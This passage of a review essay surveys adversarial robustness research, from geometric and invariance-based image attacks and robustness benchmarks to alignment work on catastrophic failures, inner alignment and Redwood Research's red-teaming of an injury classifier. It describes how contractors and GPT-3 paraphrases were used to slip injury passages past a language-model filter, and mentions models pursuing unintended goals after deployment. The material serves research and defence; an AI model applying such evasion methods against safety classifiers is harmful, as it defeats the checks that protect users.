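where a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts and φ is the angle. This resembles the inner maximum of the min-max formula, but the attacker chooses only three numbers. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore try every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 in all.

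| Data | Accuracy on ordinary images | One random movement | Worst of 10 random movements | Worst of all 775 | Worst of all 775, after L∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% | Not reported |

Adversarial training against L∞ changes made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much worse. Losing the edges of the picture does not explain the errors, because accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame.

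The usual attack methods also worked poorly on these changes. An attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps left the CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random movements and keeping the worst reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls so irregularly as the image turns that the gradient leads to poor solutions. As a defence, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random movements of each image and had them vote over several moved copies when classifying. This raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, but this defence, too, was against a kind of change that the developers knew about in advance.

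### Changes inside the limit that alter the right answer

An important change can also be small under a norm. The min-max formula assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. If this is false for some image, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the permitted range is wrong somewhere in that range. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others studied this kind of error in 2019 under the name invariance-based adversarial examples. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to norm-bounded defences in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

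Let ε∗(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the image x a different correct label. A developer who sets ε above ε∗(x) trains the classifier to ignore a change that alters the correct label. If ε is below ε∗(x), the classifier may still be fooled by harmless changes larger than ε, such as moving the digit. No ε avoids both problems if the norm measures some harmless changes as larger than some that alter the correct label.

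A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one may be no easier than classifying the images. An online commentary on *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raises this worry about any attempt to define which changes preserve an image's content. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of it. If a distance always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different ones, a program could classify any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

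They tested the problem on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 0.4 lets an attacker fade an existing white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit, and 40 people labelled samples of altered and unaltered digits. For 88% of the hand-altered digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. An automatic method changed the label of 37% of digits at the same limit.

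Tramèr and colleagues then tried these images on a network proven to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is no longer the right one for many of these images.

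This weakens the original argument for the L∞ norm. Goodfellow had found that, leaving out the 1s, the closest pair of digits in the dataset with different labels was 0.76 apart. Images outside the dataset can be much closer. Even at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, hand-made changes gave 26% of digits a new label.

Limits for colour photographs are much smaller, and Tramèr and colleagues do not show that changes of 8/255 alter the right answer on CIFAR-10. They cite other work in which changes of 25/255 fooled people and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another, and they note that some defences had aimed to resist changes of up to 32/255. On MNIST, they found that even networks trained to resist L∞ changes below 0.1 were worse than undefended ones at detecting larger changes that altered the digit.

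Excessive robustness of this kind does not reduce the ordinary test score if the dataset contains a shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even after L∞ changes of 0.4, but presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general. The tank classifier that relied on brightness was robust for the same reason.

### A contest with no limit on the change

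In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would drop norms and pay people to label the attacks instead. Most of its authors worked at Google Brain, and Goodfellow was again one of them. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), which announced the contest, said one reason for it was that real attackers are often not limited to small modifications.

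Defenders would submit a classifier that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the classifier, could submit any picture, including new photographs and computer-generated images. A single picture would break the defence if every human judge agreed that it clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently gave the other answer. To rule out classifiers that always abstain, each would have to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, without mistakes. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

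These rules are closer to the safety lists than the standard rules are. They let the classifier abstain on any strange input. Brown and colleagues wanted a guarantee that it would make no confident mistakes, partly because this would protect against accidents as well as attacks.

They also calculated how few images the standard rules cover. With 229 by 229 pixels, 256 possible values per pixel and an L∞ limit of 16, the share of all possible images that lie near any of ImageNet's 40,152 test images is at most about

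$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}}=\frac{40{,}152}{8^{52{,}441}}\approx 10^{-47{,}354}.$$

(The paper gives 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, but its formula yields the much smaller number given here.) The comparison is a weaker criticism than it seems, because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, which the contest's judges would also reject.

The organisers started with a warm-up against fixed attacks, to check that the task was feasible. Each model could abstain on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6% against L∞ changes and 4.0% against L2 changes. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still describes the organisers as checking that result and preparing the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted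 adversarial examples*, its entry in the software directory Good First Issue. The full contest apparently never took place, so it provides no evidence on whether any defence could have survived for 90 days.

A later competition tested only attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) allowed large, visible changes, as long as people could still recognise what the image showed.

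### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

Goodfellow's lecture had recommended new attack models besides norm balls, as well as messy real problems and subjects other than vision. Gilmer and colleagues proposed a practical way to start, which was to hold back some kinds of harmless change during training and use them only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of this kind. They give the example of online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on earlier advertisements. (This is perhaps the closest practical case to the standard rules, since the advertisement should still look good to viewers, although the advertiser can also redesign it.)

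The benchmark uses six attacks that developers should not train on. One limits the sum of all pixel changes and another warps the image. The other four, which Kang and colleagues designed, add worst-case fog, snow or textured noise, or alter the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. A model's score against attack A is

$$100\times\frac{\text{the model's total accuracy under }A\text{ at six strengths}}{\text{the best total accuracy from training against }A},$$

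so a score of 50 means that the model is half as accurate as models trained for that very attack. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with various L∞ limits, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| L∞ limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
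| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

These results only partly support each side of the argument. Training against small L∞ changes tripled the network's average score against attacks not used in training, so Goodfellow's statement that defences do not generalise outside the norm ball was too strong. But raising the limit on those changes from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score while making the network worse against everything else, so a researcher who looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen the wrong network.

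Training against L2 changes did better, averaging 50.7, and helped against every unfamiliar attack except fog. Training against both norms at once took twice the computation and averaged only 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training images and uses no attacks, raised another network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. This somewhat supports Goodfellow's hope for indirect methods, although adversarial training produced a much larger gain.

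A 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* added eighteen new attacks outside the Lp family to its benchmark. An average over attacks can still be misleading, since a real attacker would choose whichever works best. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report that on their own broad benchmark, the best available defence kept only 3.30% accuracy against the attack that worked best against it.

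Dai and colleagues doubt that any single model will withstand every attack people may invent, so they propose judging defences by resilience as well. A resilient model stays accurate on ordinary inputs and against known attacks, loses only limited accuracy when a new attack appears, and recovers within a short, fixed time once the defender has seen examples of it. Spam filtering already works roughly like this, and one missed message does little harm. The approach is less suitable for the settings that worried MIRI's researchers, where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

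## Whether resistance to small perturbations helps under distributional shift

Research on norm-bounded perturbations would have served the early safety agendas too, regardless of how real attackers behave, if training against the worst small change to each image also produced networks that cope with bad weather, new cameras or new hospitals. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) proposed a version of this hypothesis in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They expected progress on adversarial robustness to "go hand in hand" with better performance on more general and realistic kinds of image corruption.

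### The shifts that a small perturbation covers

The min-max formula already covers any distributional shift that moves each input by at most ε. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) writes this out as an equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]=\max_{p^*:\,W_\infty(p_0,p^*)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

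Here W∞, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest r for which moving each input by at most r can turn one distribution into the other. Every p∗ in the set comes from moving each input by at most ε, so its average loss cannot exceed the left side. Moving every input to its worst point within ε gives a distribution in the set whose average loss equals the left side, so the two sides are equal. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Staib and Jegelka, and Sinha and others, with the idea that distributional robustness generalises adversarial robustness.

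The set on the right is narrow. The limit applies to each input, not to the average, so a distribution falls outside the set if even 1% of the photographs have moved too far. The labels cannot change at all, as *Adversarial flows* (2024) points out. The developer of the office-cleaning robot has pets in 1% of the training photographs but expects them in half of the scenes where the robot will work. To reach that new distribution within the limit, changes too small to see would have to put a pet in another 49% of the photographs. The set therefore excludes even this simple change in the mix of familiar images.

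Fog is also outside the set. Suppose a photograph contains pure black and pure white, and haze pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the photograph can lose only about 6% of its contrast. Halving the contrast moves the black and white pixels by 0.25, about eight times the limit, so the equation guarantees nothing about such an image. Training against small changes might still help a network handle fog, but only experiments can show whether it does.

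### Average damage instead of worst-case damage

ImageNet-C made such experiments much easier. Its creators, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that the popularity of adversarial examples had often made "adversarial robustness" interchangeable with "robustness" in the literature. Their benchmark measures something else. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The quantity of interest is the average accuracy

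$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

where c is a corruption drawn from the set C. Every classifier faces the same damaged images, whereas an adversary fits the damage to the classifier.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each one by AlexNet's errors and average the results. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7 on this scale, against 100 for AlexNet. Most of the gain comes from its higher accuracy on uncorrupted images. On a second scale, which first subtracts each network's error rate on uncorrupted images, ResNet-50 scores 105, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Larger networks did better on both scales.

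Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against L∞ attacks, on short sequences in which an image gradually tilts, brightens or blurs. A network with this defence changed its prediction about 41% less often than one without it. Other researchers had already broken the defence, so a defence could apparently fail against attackers and still help with ordinary disturbances.

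### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford and colleagues offered a mathematical reason to expect such benefits. Suppose that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image makes a linear classifier err with probability μ, and μ is less than one half. The nearest error then lies at an L2 distance of

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This is the formula from randomised smoothing, with μ in place of 1 − p. If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies cause errors, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away, which is more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

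Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues used PGD to search for the nearest errors, the distances for most images were close to those predicted for a linear model. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier: if a proportion μ of an image's noisy copies cause errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Protecting noisy images against small changes therefore requires making errors in noise extremely rare, which is hard. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

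On this argument, testing a new defence in random noise is also an easy way to check it. Several defences that only hid their gradients gave no improvement in noise, and their inventors could have discovered this without designing an attack.

The theorem concerns Gaussian noise and L2 distance, and resistance to L∞ changes does not always bring the same benefit. The MNIST network that Mądry and his co-authors trained against L∞ changes classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an undefended network. When the noise blackened random pixels, the defended network classified 27.5% correctly and the undefended one 81.4%. The defended network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which protects against small L∞ changes but not against much else.

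Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on a controlled image task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. Test errors mostly lay near that boundary, on images that are also harder for people, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and the rest were near the boundary. This supports the connection between adversarial errors and noise, but suggests that a low error rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to the error rate on adversarial ones.

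### Fine detail and fog

Adversarial training improved accuracy on some kinds of image corruption and reduced it on others in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared adversarial training with ordinary training, training on Gaussian noise, and AutoAugment, which alters training images with a learned mixture of transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the benchmark tests those directly. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

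| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
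| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and reduced it on seven. Whether it helped overall depends on the measure. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, but the total was 8% worse when errors were divided by those of a baseline network, here the ordinarily trained one. For example, brightness changes caused errors on 5% of images after ordinary training and 13% after adversarial training. As a ratio, that increase outweighs the reduction in errors under shot noise.

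Averages over severities also hide the worst results. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors at each severity separately. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an undefended network. In the thickest fog, it was 44.2% accurate, compared with 76.6% for the undefended network.

Yin and colleagues explained the pattern through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across it and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form its fine texture. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do, and many kinds of blur change or remove high frequencies. Fog and low contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images, keeping its L2 size fixed. The adversarially trained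 network was much less sensitive than the ordinary one to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest.

The limit on the size of the perturbation probably explains this, much as it did in the linear model with core and spurious features. A small perturbation can overwrite fine texture but not broad areas of light and dark, so the network relies more on those broad areas and does badly when fog changes them.

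Frequency does not explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained the ordinary way. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images carry more of their information in the low ones.

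The benchmark also had problems. Ford and colleagues found that one network scored 57% on ImageNet photographs when a program added heavy Gaussian noise directly, but 10% on the published files, which contain the same noise but were then compressed as JPEGs, a change people can hardly see.

### Features or superficial correlations

While these results were coming out, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered another explanation, attributing adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. On this account, a network that misclassifies an altered image is using a pattern that really is predictive, and the attacker has changed that pattern without changing what people see.

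*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises their two main experiments. In one, they trained networks only on adversarial images, each with the label the attack had aimed for. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" because an attack had made an earlier network classify it as one. These labels look wrong to a person, but the new networks still classified ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In the other experiment, they removed the non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the result were harder to attack successfully but less accurate on ordinary images. The account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both can learn the same patterns from the data.

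Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, who had co-written the papers on noise and on ImageNet-C, replied in a published discussion later that year. They considered the hypothesis a special case of a principle that researchers on distributional shift already accepted, namely that models fail in new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations. A worst-case search for such failures finds adversarial examples. They cited networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail, in images that look plain grey to people.

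Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial training just makes a network depend on different superficial correlations. They called Lp robustness "mostly detached from security and real-world robustness" and asked researchers to build harder and more varied tests. Their main example was a fall in accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, but Ford and colleagues reported those figures for severe loss of contrast. The mistake does not weaken the argument, because the fall in the thickest fog was about two points larger.

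Ilyas and colleagues agreed that Lp perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand, and they thought the high-frequency result complemented their own. But they said most researchers had not seen the matter this way, and had instead regarded sensitivity to noise as a fault that better models would not have. There is less reason to expect better models to lose this sensitivity if the fragile patterns are useful for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in whether models use patterns that people cannot perceive, so finding more families of such patterns would support their thesis.

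The two sides disagreed more about what to study next than about the mechanism. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. One objection to both sides is that removing such a blind spot may stop an attacker but gives no obvious reason to expect better performance in a new setting.

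"Mostly detached" was too strong a description of the 2019 evidence on noise and several kinds of blur, where adversarial training clearly helped. But all of that evidence came from existing photographs that a program had corrupted.

### Photographs that nobody altered

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including natural shifts. Of these models, 86 used a technique intended to improve robustness.

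A model may do better on a new test set only because it is more accurate everywhere. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one, using only models without a robustness technique. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

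Suppose that models scoring 70% on the standard test usually score 58% on the new one. An adversarially trained model that scores 70% and 60% has an effective robustness of 2 points. But if the same architecture scores 76% and 64% with ordinary training, its users would be better off without the adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call the difference between the two models' scores on the new test relative robustness, and here it is −4 points.

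ImageNetV2 is a test set intended to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Across models that used a robustness technique or extra data, effective robustness to Lp attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For synthetic corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

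Adversarial training did better on neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame in each group of neighbours, so this test resembles a natural version of the norm-bounded problem. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Although the models were more consistent from frame to frame, they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still made more errors.

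The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model exceeded the prediction there by 22.7 points and had a relative robustness of 5.7 points. A painting of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses the fur texture that a photograph would show, so a network that ignores fine texture may well have an advantage. The model also had a component that removed noise from its internal features, which may explain part of the gain.

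*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other data. After adjustment for ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack gave little or no further information about performance on natural shifts, though it was informative about artificial corruptions.

Taori and colleagues considered adversarial examples a real security problem and did not want people to stop working on them because of these results. Their evidence counts against one argument for that work, the hope that its methods would also help with natural shifts.

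### Attacks under unfamiliar conditions

A system may also face an attacker and unfamiliar conditions at the same time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether robust accuracy itself survives a shift. They attacked images from new collections and images with the ImageNet-C kinds of damage, which amounts to estimating the formula

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

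for models whose training used p₀. They also tried six unfamiliar attacks on the original test images. In all, they evaluated 706 models.

The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy on familiar images scored 70.7% on those images, 44.4% on shifted images and 35.8% under the unfamiliar attacks. Across all CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on shifted images, but by 30 in fog and 32 under low contrast. Under Gaussian noise, the average loss was 9 points, but one method lost 46.

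Models that scored higher on familiar images usually scored higher on shifted ones too, so progress on the standard leaderboard partly carried over. Li and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing, because the best model lost about 30 points across both kinds of test while the weakest in their main comparison lost about 18. But both models kept between 56% and 58% of their original robust accuracy, so the larger loss mostly reflects a higher starting point.

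Li and colleagues extended the trend to predict that existing methods would reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images. Extra data, larger networks and varied training images gave limited or no improvement beyond the trend, although a few adversarial training methods looked more promising. Robustness to Lp attacks also correlated poorly with robustness to other kinds of attack.

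### Adapting a network to a new task

The best results in favour of adversarial training come from transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on one dataset to another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones on 12 other image datasets. In the simplest version, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features. The adversarially trained networks reached 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, against 60.1% for ordinary ones. On photographs of aircraft, the figures were 44.2% and 38.5%. On flowers, pets and textures, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

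The gains were smaller when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network, but adversarially trained networks still matched or beat ordinary ones on nearly every dataset, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. With one architecture, adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, after retraining, from 96.1% to 97.3%. The best adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for programs that locate objects in a picture.

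The best amount of adversarial training depended on the new task. The best L2 limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that training with a large limit removes fine detail that some tasks need. CIFAR images are tiny and contain little fine detail. When they shrank the other datasets' images to the same size, the datasets' accuracy curves became much more alike.

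These results show that adversarial training can produce more useful internal features, but transfer learning is an easier problem than the one Amodei and his co-authors posed. In transfer learning, the developer has labelled examples from the new task and can use them to find out which features still work. A system deployed in an unfamiliar office usually has no such examples.

### Vision-language models

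CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned images, shows that a model can cope well with natural shifts with almost no resistance to small perturbations. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that one version correctly classifies 68.4% of ImageNet photographs and 61.9% of ImageNetV2 without further training. On ImageNet-R, which has fewer classes, it scores 77.6%. Under attack, its accuracy is at most 0.01% on all three. *R-TPT* (2025) reports a similar contrast for another version of CLIP, whose accuracy under attack was 0.1% on ImageNet.

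Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the first model's ImageNet accuracy to 81.3% but reduced its ImageNet-R accuracy to 65.6%. Its accuracy under attack remained zero, so a test with small perturbations would not have detected the change. CLIP is also a counterexample to the claim that a model must resist small perturbations before it can handle natural shifts.

Adversarial fine-tuning can make models less accurate under distributional shift. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with the name of a different object attached. Ordinary CLIP models did better on both. The paper compared six adversarially fine-tuned models with four ordinary ones,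 so differences between the underlying models may account for part of the gap. SigLIP2, a newer family with a different training method, did best overall.

The method of fine-tuning also matters. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that using CLIP's original training method during adversarial fine-tuning makes the model more robust across other datasets and shifts. The method in *AGFT* (2026) has the best accuracy on ImageNet-R and on a set of sketches, with and without attacks, but a rival method does better on ImageNet itself. Both results come from comparing adversarial methods with one another, so they do not show that a defended CLIP performs better under natural shifts than an undefended one.

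### Which shifts benefit

Adversarial training helps most reliably when the shift disturbs fine detail, as random noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and some kinds of blur do. It can also help with renditions such as paintings, and with new tasks for which the developer has labelled examples. It makes performance worse under fog, low contrast and changes in brightness. It gives no consistent benefit on new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, and it usually still reduces ordinary accuracy. On video frames, it makes the answers more stable but less often correct.

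The hypothesis therefore holds for only a limited group of shifts, most of which resemble small perturbations more than a robot's first encounter with a pet. Nearly all of these experiments also required the model to give an answer for every image, so they measured its accuracy in unfamiliar conditions but not its ability to recognise those conditions and signal for help.

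## What alignment researchers wanted from adversarial robustness, 2018 to 2023

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, were interested in adversarial training mostly for reasons unrelated to altered pixels. Some wanted a system that would never do anything disastrous, even in a situation nobody had foreseen. Others worried that a system trained to earn a high score would exploit mistakes in the scoring. Both concerns were reasons to search for a model's worst errors, but neither was a reason to limit the search to small changes to the input.

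### Errors that must not happen even once

Paul Christiano described the first concern in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), published a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A learner that improves only by making mistakes cannot avoid such events.

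Christiano assumes that the developer has an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who can judge whether any record of what an agent saw and did is catastrophic. The oracle should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. The records can be invented, so the oracle can start judging them before the agent has acted in the real world. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle.

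Let τ(π, e) be the record that results when an agent with policy π acts in environment e, let r be its reward, and let C be 1 for a catastrophic record and 0 for any other. The developer's aim is then roughly

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[r(\tau(\pi,e))\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\tau(\pi,e))=0\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The min-max formula for norm-bounded perturbations covers only inputs within ε of a known one, and it counts every wrong label as an error. Christiano's condition covers every plausible situation, however different from the training data, but doesn't count ordinary mistakes as failures. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a plastic bag loses some reward but still satisfies the condition. Developers also can't reuse existing labels, as they can for small perturbations, so somebody has to judge each new situation.

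The condition makes sense only if some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. As noted in a comment on the essay, no policy can do this if the oracle evaluates only outcomes, because some environments would produce a disaster whatever the agent does. The oracle therefore has to evaluate the agent's decisions too.

With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. A competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes, but the search would take exponential time. Christiano instead proposes a game in which a second agent, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and wins if the record is catastrophic. The developer trains the agent on each loss and lets it act in the real world only after the adversary has failed several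 times in a row.

In early 2018, Christiano narrowed his focus to malign failures, in which a system remains competent but works towards an unintended goal. He was more hopeful about eliminating these than benign failures, in which a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. He considered it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon has failed benignly, so most research on adversarial examples concerned failures he was willing to tolerate.

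Christiano saw three ways to make progress: adversarial training, verification and transparency, which researchers now usually call interpretability. The main weakness of adversarial training is that the adversary may miss some failures. He imagined that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of searching would uncover about 16 failures and a year only about 24, while the real world might contain many more.

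Verification would replace the search for failures with a proof, but someone has to state formally what the proof should rule out. Christiano suggested, among other things, using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification for a faster system. Interpretability means examining a network's internal workings. Christiano argued that training makes a network competent only in the parts it exercises, so a malign failure would have to use parts that also run on ordinary training data, where researchers could study them. This makes malign failures easier to look for, although a researcher would still have to recognise what those parts might do on other inputs.

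Evan Hubinger developed these ideas in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He worried about a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input after deployment. An adversary may be unable to construct that input, so Hubinger proposed letting it describe a kind of situation instead. Christiano had also considered letting the adversary alter the model's internal computations. Unlike a norm limit, both proposals give the adversary more freedom, which makes its search easier.

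### Injuries in fan fiction

Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, tested a version of this approach in a project that Christiano had proposed. Daniel Ziegler, who led the paper, explained the project's purpose in the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divided the alignment problem into two parts: people may be unable to tell whether an action is good, and a single bad action may do too much damage. The project addressed only the second part, so the researchers chose a task in which people could easily recognise a failure.

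*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The researchers trained a classifier to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury, and they counted any injury it missed as a catastrophe.

They started with 166,210 labelled passages, mostly built from fan fiction, then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but received an injury score below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Like the fast gradient sign method, the highlighting used the classifier's gradient, but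 the contractors could change as much of the text as they liked. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples.

| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

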